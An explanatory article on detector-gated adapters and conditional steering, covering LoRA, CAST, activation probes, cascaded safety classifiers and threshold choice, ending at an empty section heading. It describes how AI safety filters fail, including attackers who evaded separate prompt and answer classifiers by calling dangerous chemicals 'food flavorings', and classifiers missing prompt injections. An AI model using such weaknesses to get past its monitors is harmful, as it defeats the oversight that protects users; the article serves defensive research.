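# Conditional Model Adapters That Switch When an Input Is Detected: How They Work and How They Fail

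## What is a detector-gated adapter?

A detector-gated adapter is a small addition to a trained AI model that changes the model's behaviour only on inputs that match a chosen pattern. Researchers have used these adapters to make chatbots refuse harmful requests and to give general models specialist knowledge of one field. A related design sends matching inputs to a different model.

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) prepared an addition that pushes a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 Chat, towards refusing. When the addition acted on every input, the model refused a request to name two countries that use the euro. The researchers then made the addition conditional. As the model processed an input, the system scored how similar the model's internal state was to a reference pattern drawn from harmful requests, and it applied the addition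 only if the score fell on the harmful side of a cut-off. With this change, the model answered the euro question and still refused a harmful request.

The system has three parts. The detector scores an input, or the model's internal state, for a given pattern called the trigger, in this case harmfulness. The gate turns that score into a decision, which may be either on or off, or a strength between 0 and 1. An on-or-off gate switches on when the score is above a threshold (or, in some systems, below it). The third part is the switched computation, which is whatever runs differently when the gate is on. The base model is the model as it runs when the gate is off.

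Developers can build and replace these parts separately. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a system in which a classifier first checks whether an input concerns shutting the model down. The system can intervene only if the result is positive, and it uses the smallest of up to five strengths that meets its conditions. The parts can also fail separately, as when the detector scores an input correctly but the switched computation produces a bad answer.

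### Weights, hidden states and adapters

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, and each list holds 4,096 numbers. The list at a given layer is called the hidden state, and it is the model's representation of the text at that point. Each layer transforms the hidden state using weights, which are numbers fixed by training and stored in large grids (matrices). After the last layer, the model predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Although the weights are the same for every request, the hidden states differ, so a detector can read something about the request from them.

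An adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour without retraining the whole of it. The kind that matters most here is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Inside a layer, the model multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W to get Wx. Ordinary retraining would adjust every entry of W. Hu and colleagues froze W instead and trained two thin matrices, A and B, whose product they added to it:

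W + s·BA

The number s is a fixed scale. A reduces the input to a short list of r numbers, where r is the rank, and B expands that list back to full length. The adapter is called "low-rank" because it can shift the layer's output along only r directions, however large W is.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. An adapter of rank r for that matrix needs r × (inputs + outputs) parameters, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this count for matrices of about this width. At rank 16, the adapter has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% of the original. Hu and colleagues reported a far greater reduction for GPT-3, a model that takes up 350 gigabytes. They adapted two kinds of matrix in each layer at rank 4, and the adapter took up 35 megabytes. At such sizes, a developer can keep a hundred adapters beside one model, which makes it practical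 to choose among them for each request.

A steering vector is cruder. It is a fixed direction v added to the hidden state h to push behaviour one way:

h′ = h + α·v

Researchers often obtain v by comparing hidden states on examples that show a behaviour, such as refusing, with hidden states on examples that do not. The number α sets the strength of the steering, which has no effect if α is too small and makes the text incoherent if α is too large. A steering vector adds the same amount each time, whereas an adapter's contribution, s·B(Ax), varies with x. The euro example used a steering vector.

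### The two designs

In the first design, the in-place change, the same model answers but with its weights or hidden states altered for that input. For a low-rank adapter, the layer computes

y = Wx + g(x)·s·B(Ax)

where g(x) is the gate. At g(x) = 0 the layer returns Wx, as in the base model. At g(x) = 1 the adapter acts in full, and values between give a partial effect. The notation is slightly loose, because the x beside W is the list of numbers arriving at this layer, while the gate may depend on the whole request, on a single token or on a hidden state from an earlier layer. *FiLoRA* (2026) has a version with several adapters on one matrix, each scaled by its own gate between 0 and 1. Its gates depend only on the text of the instruction and keep their values while the model writes its answer. The steering version of the formula is h′ = h + g(x)·α·v.

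A program can implement a closed gate by multiplying the adapter's output by zero or by skipping the adapter altogether, and the two methods are not quite equivalent. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method to add sound to an embedding model, which turns text and images into lists of numbers for search. Companies store those lists in bulk, so even a slight change in the model's output would make new lists inconsistent with the stored ones. When the gate is closed, the program returns before any adapter arithmetic starts, so the output matches the base model's bit for bit, however long the adapter has trained. This gate is also unusually easy to control because the part of the software that receives audio opens it, and no detector has to infer the input type. With a detector, the output still matches the base model's whenever the gate stays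 closed, but the gate may stay closed on different inputs from the ones the developer intended.

The second design is rerouting, in which a different component or a different model handles the input:

output = M₂(x) if d(x) ≥ t, and M₁(x) otherwise

Here d(x) is the detector's score, t is the threshold, M₁ is the model that normally answers and M₂ is the alternative. When a user has asked for M₁ and the system passes the request to M₂, M₂ is the fallback model. It may differ from M₁ in any respect, including size and training, whereas an in-place change leaves the original weights in place. With either design, the user sees the reply but not the switch. If nobody tells the user about the switch, it is a silent intervention.

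Some systems fall between the two. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attached a small side network that reads the base model's hidden states without altering them and produces its own next-token scores. When the detector flags an input as unsafe, the system blends the side network's scores with the base model's or uses the side network's alone.

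### Filters, mixtures of experts and always-on adapters

Many AI services already use a detector to filter content. A separate classifier reads the model's input or output, and the service blocks whatever breaks the rules. Like a detector-gated adapter, this filter has a detector, a trigger and a threshold, and it makes the same kinds of errors. But it has no switched computation, so it can only pass or block the content. The difference can be hard to see from the outside, since a gated system that steers towards refusal also ends in a refusal. In that case, though, the model itself writes the refusal, under an altered hidden state, and the same machinery could also have made the answer more cautious or better informed.

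Mixture-of-experts models resemble detector-gated adapters more closely, because they also send different inputs through different weights. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. But developers train the router with the rest of the model to improve its predictions, and nobody specifies beforehand which inputs belong to which expert. Vaidya, Ho and colleagues (2026) do something similar with low-rank adapters in *Queryable LoRA*. Their router mixes small updates from a shared stock, guided by the model's current state and optionally by an instruction, and they judge it by the error of the resulting predictions.

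Such a router has no declared trigger, so even if it sends a legal question to an expert that mostly handles poetry, that decision can be called wrong only if it makes the predictions worse. In a detector-gated system, someone has specified what the gate should detect, so a tester can mark each decision right or wrong. The detector may well be a trained network too, but it is trained to recognize the declared pattern.

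The last related design is the same adapter without the gate. *Adaptive Utilization of Low-Rank Adaptation via Conditioned Gating* (2026) shows that its formula reduces to ordinary LoRA when the gate is fixed at 1 for all inputs. Most adapters run without a gate. Hu and colleagues recommend adding BA into W once and for all, so that the adapter adds no delay when the model runs. The merged matrix acts on every input, so a developer who wants to decide request by request has to keep A and B separate from W. Steering also began without a gate, and *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) lists several well-known methods that apply the same steering to all inputs.

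### Why put a gate on the change

People build gated systems mainly because a change applied to every input tends to lower performance on ordinary ones. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes this trade-off as a persistent challenge for steering, and Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured it in *PatchBench*. They steered four open models towards refusal and gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Always-on steering lowered the scores by 6.2 to 21.6 percentage points, while gated steering lowered them by 0.07 to 3.4. But the gated models refused less often on harmful prompts that the models had previously answered and on close variants of them, at 58.5% to 82.5% of the time, compared with 87.1% to 95.6% when steering was always on. The gated models also still refused some harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones.

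Krishna and colleagues found a similar advantage for safety training. On Zephyr-7B, an always-on low-rank adapter cut harmful compliance by 93% on one benchmark and kept 90% of the model's score on a test of ordinary conversation. Their gated system also cut harmful compliance by 93%, but kept 98% of the conversation score. The gated system used a different adapter, a side network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate. Without a gate, the side network at its best setting cut harmful compliance by only 45% and kept 91% of the conversation score. The gate let them run the side network at full strength, because the damage to conversation was then almost entirely limited to requests the detector had flagged.

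*When to Adapt* (Hou and Wang, 2026) reports the most dramatic figures. It trained adapters for Qwen3-8B on news classification, then tested the model on legal reasoning. The base model scored 71.91%, the model with an always-on adapter 44.67%, and the model with a conditional adapter 72.53%. The always-on adapter had also scored higher on news, at 90.29% against 86.47%, so harder training may have contributed to its drop on law. But a gentler always-on version, which roughly matched the conditional adapter on news, still scored only 61.08% on law. These results come from single training runs, and the drop was specific to law. On medical and science questions, the first always-on adapter scored slightly above the base model. A developer who leaves out the gate therefore has to find out which subjects are harmed, and these may be far from the one the adapter was trained for.

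### Four outcomes and three rates

For an on-or-off gate, each input ends in one of four ways.

| | Gate switches on | Gate stays off |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | Correct on | Missed trigger (false negative) |
| Trigger absent | Unintended activation (false positive) | Correct off |

Three rates summarise the counts. Recall is how often the gate switches on when the input has the trigger, calculated as correct on / (correct on + missed triggers). The false-positive rate is how often the gate switches on when the input lacks the trigger, calculated as unintended activations / (unintended activations + correct off). Precision is the share of activations that are correct. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the false-positive rate.

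Unlike recall and false-positive rate, precision depends on how common the trigger is. Suppose a hypothetical detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. On a test set of 450 inputs with the trigger and 500 without, the gate switches on correctly 405 times and wrongly 10 times, so precision is about 98%. In a service where one request in a thousand carries the trigger, the same detector catches 90 of the 100 triggered requests in every 100,000, but also fires on 1,998 ordinary ones, so precision drops to about 4%.

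Published results often report what the whole system did, which can make the detector's error rates hard to work out. Lee and colleagues tested their gated Qwen model on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from zero to 2.2% on harmless ones. The detector's recall may differ from 90.7%, because the base model already refused nearly half the harmful prompts and the gate may have missed any number of those without affecting the refusal rate. If only the additional refusals count as proof that the gate switched on, its recall could be anything from about 45% upwards. The 2.2% is likewise a minimum for the false-positive rate, since the gate may also have switched on for harmless prompts that the model went on to answer.

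Unintended activations are even harder to count when a gate's strength is continuous. In Hou and Wang's smaller model, at least part of the adapter's pattern-matching fired on 26% to 28% of tokens in text from outside its field. But the adapter's average contribution there was only about 0.08% of the size of the hidden state, and accuracy barely fell in one test and rose slightly in the other. Whether those tokens count as unintended activations depends on how strong an effect the tester counts as "on".

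## How does the detector decide that an input matches?

### Text or hidden states

A detector can read the text of a request, or it can read the hidden states that the model forms while processing that text. A detector of text is usually a separate classifier, often a smaller language model, and it needs no access to the inside of the model it protects. A detector of hidden states is called a probe. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies the hidden state h by a list of learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

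score = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ squeezes the raw number inside the brackets, which is called the logit. Developers fit w and b to labelled examples while keeping the model's own weights fixed.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe saves this computation only if the model has to process the text anyway. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out that scoring text from elsewhere requires a full pass through the model, and that the near-zero figure for added computation also leaves out the work of storing and moving the hidden states.

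Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is that when a probe averages its scores over a whole document, one harmful paragraph barely changes the average. Using the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest-scoring short window, instead of the average gave better results.

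Text classifiers can also fail badly on unfamiliar data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two existing classifiers trained to catch prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads. One flagged only 4.2% of benign inputs, but it caught just 8% of indirect injections and none of the plainly harmful requests. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of benign inputs. Neither classifier was built to catch harmful requests, so the first one's failure on those is less serious than its failure on indirect injections.

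It is less clear which kind of detector better withstands a determined attacker. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output, but Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Prompt, token or whole exchange

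A detector that reads only the prompt can decide before the model writes anything. It runs once, and the gate keeps the same setting for the whole answer. However, it can miss requests that look harmless until the model starts to answer them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's safety filter, which used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer as it was generated. Attackers exploited this separation. For example, they told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer on its own read like a recipe. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which rereads the growing answer together with the prompt. Paid testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the new design, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. That is less than half the rate, but the estimate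 is imprecise because it rests on only two vulnerabilities. The exchange classifier also took 50% more compute to run.

Reading token by token brings a different difficulty, because a single odd token can produce a high score. A common remedy is a running average of the logits:

eₜ = a·sₜ + (1 − a)·eₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the logit at the current token and eₜ is the smoothed value that the gate compares with its threshold. With a = 0.5, a starting value of 0 and a threshold of 5, a single logit of 8 followed by zeros gives smoothed values of 4, 2 and 1, so the gate stays off. Three logits of 8 in a row give 4, 6 and 7, so the gate switches on at the second token.

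Training a token-by-token probe is also awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The probe could then give a harmless opening a low score, even in an exchange that later turned harmful.

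### On or off, or how much

A gate can return a strength instead of a yes or no, so that doubtful inputs are steered more weakly. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses such a gate in a steering method aimed at TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The detector scores a prompt by how far its hidden state lies from those of a reference set of TruthfulQA questions. Steering is at full strength up to a chosen percentile of the reference questions' scores and weakens beyond it. With that percentile set to 70, the average strength was about 85% on the reference questions and no more than 7.3% on school mathematics problems. On general factual questions, which are more like TruthfulQA, it was 15.9% in one set-up and 49.9% in another.

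Calibrating this gate requires no examples of ordinary inputs, which is useful when nobody can list everything users might ask. But the gate has no sharp cutoff, so it also applies some steering to many inputs outside the intended field.

### Conditional activation steering, step by step

The euro example in the previous section came from conditional activation steering (CAST), an early and unusually simple version of the idea. Lee and colleagues published it in 2024 and presented it at ICLR in 2025. CAST's detector reads hidden states, checks only the prompt, and returns yes or no.

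The method starts with pairs of contrasting prompts. The researchers had a language model write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories, 4,050 in all, and paired each with a random instruction from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. A typical pair combined a request to mock a Muslim classmate with a request for a list of world religions. They ran every prompt through the model they wanted to steer and, at each layer, averaged the hidden states over the prompt's tokens, so that each prompt became one point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

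Next they subtracted the mean of all the points and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the points spread out most. That direction is the condition vector, c, and each layer has its own. The researchers hoped that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts would account for most of the spread, but prompts also differ in length and style, so they still had to check how well each layer's vector separated the two groups.

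CAST tests a new prompt by projecting the prompt's hidden state h onto c, which keeps only the part of h along c, and taking the cosine similarity between h and that projection. In two dimensions, with h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. (The working version also applies a squashing function to the projection, which changes the numbers.) The similarity is high whenever h lies close to the line through c, whether h points in the same direction as c or the opposite one. Harmful prompts may therefore score higher than harmless ones at one layer and lower at another.

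Lee and colleagues used a program to search for the comparison direction, layer and threshold together. It tried combinations from the first half of the model's layers and kept the one with the highest F1 score on the contrasting prompts. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only if both are high. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open chat model, the resulting rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. For Zephyr, it was to steer when the similarity at layer 2 is above 0.558. Lee and colleagues warn that the method is highly sensitive to these settings and that no single search range suits all models.

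If the prompt passes the test, the system adds the refusal vector at every later step of the answer. It does not check again.

The researchers compared each model unmodified, with always-on steering, and with CAST. None of the test prompts were used to build the vectors. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

| Model | Harmful: base | Harmful: always on | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: base | Harmless: always on | Harmless: CAST |
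|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 (32B) | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

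The always-on columns help separate the detector's errors from the steering's. Danube refused only 77.1% of harmful prompts even when steering was always on, so much of its shortfall comes from a weak refusal vector. Hermes refused 98.0% with always-on steering and 83.3% with CAST. If steering has the same effect when the detector switches it on as when it is always on, the Hermes detector must have missed at least 14.7% of the harmful prompts.

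CAST can also combine conditions. The researchers rewrote Alpaca prompts to involve hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice or crime planning, and made a condition vector for each subject. The rule "refuse if hate speech or legal opinion" runs two checks, at layers 7 and 4 in Hermes, and steers if either succeeds. It therefore also steers when either check succeeds by mistake. Reversing a check's comparison makes the rule steer when the input doesn't match, so a health assistant can refuse everything that fails the health check. This worked even for subjects absent from training, such as gambling and malware, because the rule only has to recognise health. But reversal also swaps the effects of the detector's two kinds of error, so a health question that it misses now gets a refusal. The approach also worked less well for legal opinions than for hate speech, which differs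 more in meaning from the other categories.

### What later work changed

The harmless test prompts for CAST came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, and few of them resembled harmful requests. Canesse and colleagues included CAST in a harder test, where they saw gated models refuse harmless prompts that looked like harmful ones. For each harmful prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless prompts that kept its sentence structure or reused its alarming words.

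The threshold search has also given poorer results elsewhere. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* applied CAST's procedure to three newer models to make their text less toxic, and the best F1 scores were between 70.5% and 72.9%. A gate that is always on would score 66.7% on an evenly split set of prompts. In use, the gate often failed to switch on at all, especially with Gemma 2. The paper proposes a competing method, which may have been tuned more carefully than CAST, but the result fits Lee and colleagues' warning about sensitivity.

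That competing method scales the steering continuously, and several other successors have also moved toward continuous scaling. *ALTSTEER* (2026) lists some of them. AdaSteer varies the strength using two directions in the hidden state, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. AlphaSteer learns a steering rule under a constraint meant to leave harmless inputs alone, and SafeSwitch replaces the similarity test with a trained probe. *GAPS* (2026) divides the decision further by giving each number in the hidden state its own gate. One part of the gate depends on how well that number separates the two kinds of example in general, and another part depends on whether the number needs changing at the current token. If all of these extra gates are set to 1, GAPS is equivalent to CAST.

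### Two-stage detectors

A service with millions of users has a problem that CAST's experiments did not raise. An accurate detector may be too expensive to run on every request, and a cheap one may make too many mistakes. Two-stage detectors use the cheap one to decide which requests the expensive one should see. If the cheap stage costs c₁, the expensive stage costs c₂, and a fraction f of requests goes on to the second, the average cost is

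c₁ + f·c₂

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposed such an arrangement, in which probes check all traffic and pass uncertain cases to larger models. Anthropic's second-generation filter, which is triggered by help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, is the best-documented version built for a public service. Cunningham and colleagues first paired two classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. Roughly 10% of traffic reached the second stage, and the first stage used about 77% of the total compute. They then put a probe in the first stage, which brought its compute per input, c₁, close to zero.

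In the final system the probe reads the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange as well, and the system combines the two logits:

final = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The probe's score still counts in the final decision because the two detectors make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges collected from attackers, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. On the same exchanges, combining the probe and classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. The probe also flagged benign scientific questions more often, but this matters less when a flag only leads to a second check.

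The researchers compared four designs:

| Design | Compute cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

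The last row's refusal rate comes from a trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1% more computation on the traffic of an older model, Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

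The savings in computation are large however they are measured, but the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares 0.05% with the 0.38% published for its first generation, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries. The two middle designs refused less than the final one. The paper also defines the 0.05% as a share of all queries, whereas Anthropic's summary describes it as a share of harmless ones. Some of the refused requests may well have been dangerous, so the figure isn't a direct measure of the false-positive rate.

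The second stage of a cascade also can't catch anything the first stage misses, because it only checks inputs that the first stage flags. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful requests and the second confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for flagging inputs as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the first of their two classifiers flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

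Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on the probe's score. Inputs that score below the lower threshold are treated as harmless, and those above the upper one as harmful. Only inputs that score between the two go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it doesn't catch the probe's confident mistakes. With about 8% of cases passed on, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

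The small model's uncertainty is a rough guide to when a larger model will help, because the larger model may do no better on the same input. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to predict directly when the larger model would help. They ran two versions of Meta's Llama Guard safety classifier, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on labelled conversations and marked an example as hard only if the small one was wrong and the large one was right. The router learned to recognise hard examples from the small classifier's final hidden state, which is already computed when that classifier runs.

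On one test set, the small classifier had an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A perfect router would have reached 0.81 while using the large classifier on only 5.09% of examples. It would beat the large classifier because the small one is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. But a perfect router would need the correct answers in advance. SafeRoute's trained router averaged an F1 of 0.50 at identifying hard examples across six test sets, compared with 0.35 for a rule based on the small classifier's uncertainty, though the rule did better on one set. Overall, SafeRoute came close to the large classifier's accuracy with less delay, but fell well short of a perfect router.

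### Setting the threshold

Every detector described here needs at least one threshold, and moving it exchanges one kind of error for the other. Suppose an invented detector is meant to recognise requests for personal medical advice, and gives eight inputs these scores:

| Input | Trigger present? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with my blood thinner? | Yes | 0.94 |
| Does this rash look like shingles? | Yes | 0.81 |
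| Write a scene where a doctor diagnoses measles | No | 0.72 |
| Should I stop my tablets before surgery? | Yes | 0.63 |
| Who discovered penicillin? | No | 0.48 |
| I get dizzy when I stand up | Yes | 0.37 |
| How do I treat rust on a car? | No | 0.22 |
| Name two rivers in France | No | 0.05 |

The measles scene scores higher than two real requests for advice, so no threshold gets everything right. Three possible settings give these results:

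| Threshold | Missed triggers | Unintended activations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.67 |

The best setting depends on the rule for choosing it. CAST chooses the setting with the highest F1, which here is 0.30. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues instead set each detector to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and then measured how many attacks got through. If the limit here were one unintended activation in four, the choice would be 0.55, which misses fewer triggers than 0.75. Kramár and colleagues weighted each kind of error, with the heaviest weight on false alarms from ordinary traffic, and minimised the total. If an unintended activation counts three times as much as a missed trigger, the totals for 0.30, 0.55 and 0.75 are 6, 4 and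 2, so the choice is 0.75.

The examples used to choose the threshold matter as much as the rule for choosing it. CAST's search used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On such a set, F1 gives false alarms far less weight than they would have in a service where harmful requests are rare. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that the best threshold for its own probe varied widely between datasets. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold on a different kind of data from the test data, so their results include some of the drop in performance that unfamiliar inputs cause.

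A developer may also deliberately accept many false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's filters responded to the question "What is protein?" by moving the user to a less capable model. The article attributes the strictness to the model's hacking abilities, which make a missed trigger unusually dangerous.

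## How can a model be changed in place for a single input?

Once a detector flags an input, the system has to change how the model processes that input without changing how it processes the next one. It can merge an adapter into the weights and remove it afterwards, run the adapter on a side branch, or add a steering vector to the hidden state.

### Merge, side branch or steering vector

To merge an adapter, the program multiplies B by A, adds the scaled product to W, and runs the model as usual. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting the scaled product recovers W, so the program can then add a different adapter. They had in mind a model that switches between tasks and handles many requests after each merge. A gated system would have to merge before every flagged input and subtract after it.

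A side branch leaves W alone and adds the adapter's output to Wx. In exact arithmetic the output is the same as with a merge, as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) writes out:

(W + s·BA)x = Wx + s·B(Ax)

Suppose W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), A is the row (1, −1), B is the column (1, 2), s is 0.5 and x is (4, 2). Merging the adapter into W gives a matrix with the rows (2.5, −0.5) and (2, 2), which turns x into (9, 12). If the adapter runs as a side branch instead, Wx is (8, 10) and Ax is 2, so the adapter adds 0.5 × 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 2), and the sum is again (9, 12). With a gate at half strength, both methods give (8.5, 11). Computers round their results, so the two outputs may differ slightly.

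The equality depends on where the adapter is placed. *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts LoRA, which runs beside the weight matrix, with an older kind of adapter that comes after the matrix and includes a nonlinear step. No single merged matrix can reproduce the older kind for every input, so it must be computed separately.

A server usually keeps one copy of the weights and runs many requests through it at once. Merging an adapter overwrites that copy, so the adapter affects every request that uses those weights, flagged or not, until the program subtracts it. A side branch leaves the copy unchanged. Hugging Face's adapter library, PEFT (2024), lets a developer assign a different adapter to each input in a group, but if the weights already contain a merged adapter, the program stops with an error until the developer removes it.

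Merging also takes more arithmetic than the side branch for short requests. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, forming BA takes about 268 million multiplications, while the side branch takes 131,072 per token. One merge therefore takes as many multiplications as running the side branch on 2,048 tokens, and the program must form BA again to subtract it unless it has stored the product. Merging suits an adapter that stays on for long periods better than one that may switch at every request.

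Adding a steering vector changes no weights and takes only one addition for each number in the hidden state. *Jailbreak Antidote* (2024) shifts only about 5% of those numbers, because information about safety is concentrated in a small part of the hidden state. Other versions let the added vector depend on the hidden state, which gives steering some of an adapter's flexibility.

### Three gated designs

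If a gate reads hidden states that its own adapter has already altered, the adapter can affect whether the gate switches it on. Three recent systems avoid this in different ways.

*CLEAR* (2026) describes a safety adapter on a side branch, scaled by a gate g between 0 and 1. The system runs every prompt through the model twice. In the first run the adapter is off, and the system averages the hidden states from three middle and later layers. A small neural network computes g from that average. The second run uses the adapter at strength g, and the system keeps that strength for the whole answer.

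The researchers trained the gate and the adapter together on 261,559 examples from WildJailbreak, a collection of plain and disguised requests, about half of them harmful. The adapter learned only from the harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer such as a refusal. The gate learned from the labels, with an extra penalty for each pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt:

max(0, m − (g_harmful − g_harmless))

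Here m is the gap the researchers want between the two scores. With m = 0.7, their setting for one of the models, scores of 0.9 for the harmful prompt and 0.4 for the harmless one give a penalty of 0.2. An on-or-off gate could separate these prompts with a threshold of 0.5. But this gate's score also sets the adapter's strength, so the harmless prompt would get nearly half as much of the adapter as the harmful one.

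Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration*, begin with evidence that no single correction suits every input. They took questions from TruthfulQA that a model had answered wrongly and compared its hidden states for the right and wrong answers. The size and direction of the difference varied widely between questions. Their system, MARI, therefore trains several small adapters that edit one hidden state, for example at the last token of the prompt:

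h′ = h + γ·U(Vᵀh + b)

The matrices U and V are thin, like B and A in LoRA, b is a short list of constants, and γ sets the strength. During training, each example mainly updates the adapter that already handles it best, so the adapters come to specialise. When the system is in use, the right answer isn't available, so it tries all the adapters and keeps the one whose prediction has the lowest entropy, −Σ p log p. A prediction of 90% to 10% between two options has an entropy of 0.33, and one of 60% to 40% has 0.67, so MARI would keep the first. A low-entropy prediction can still be wrong. In tests on Llama 3, Yu and colleagues found that this rule picked a best-performing adapter at least 81.74% of the time.

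MARI's gate measures how far a small disturbance spreads through the model. A separate adapter, which is not used to generate the answer, slightly changes the hidden state. The system then measures how far each later layer's output is from its value in an undisturbed run. Yu and colleagues call the median of these distances the energy. Using the median limits the influence of one unusual layer. For example, distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 3.0 give an energy of 0.6. MARI applies the chosen adapter if the energy reaches a threshold, and otherwise the base model answers.

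Yu and colleagues chose the threshold using a small set of examples, which they labelled as suitable or unsuitable for the edit based on its measured outcome. The trigger is therefore something like "inputs that this edit improves", which nobody could recognise from the subject alone. They usually set the gate to block 90% of the unsuitable examples. The formula in the main text would let 90% of them through, but the appendix gives the opposite rule, which fits the reported results.

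The third design is the side network of Krishna and colleagues, which blends its own next-token scores with the base model's:

softmax(λ·z_base + (1 − λ)·z_side)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and λ sets the base model's share of the blended scores. Suppose the next token can only be "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model scores them 2 and 0, and the side network scores them 0 and 4. The base model alone gives "Sure" a probability of 88%. At λ = 0.5, the blended scores are 1 and 2, and the probability drops to 27%. At λ = 0, only the side network's scores are used, and the probability is about 2%.

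Krishna and colleagues set λ to 1 for inputs that the detector classed as safe and to a lower, fixed value for the rest, though in principle λ could vary smoothly with the detector's score. The side network doesn't change the hidden states, so it and the detector can share one pass through the base model. Together they add less than 2% to the computation.

Krishna and colleagues also built a larger adapter by copying the model's last two layers and training only the copies. This adapter starts with the base model's behaviour, so it writes better text than the small side network, but together with the detector it adds almost 8% to the computation.

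### What the gate adds to the adapter

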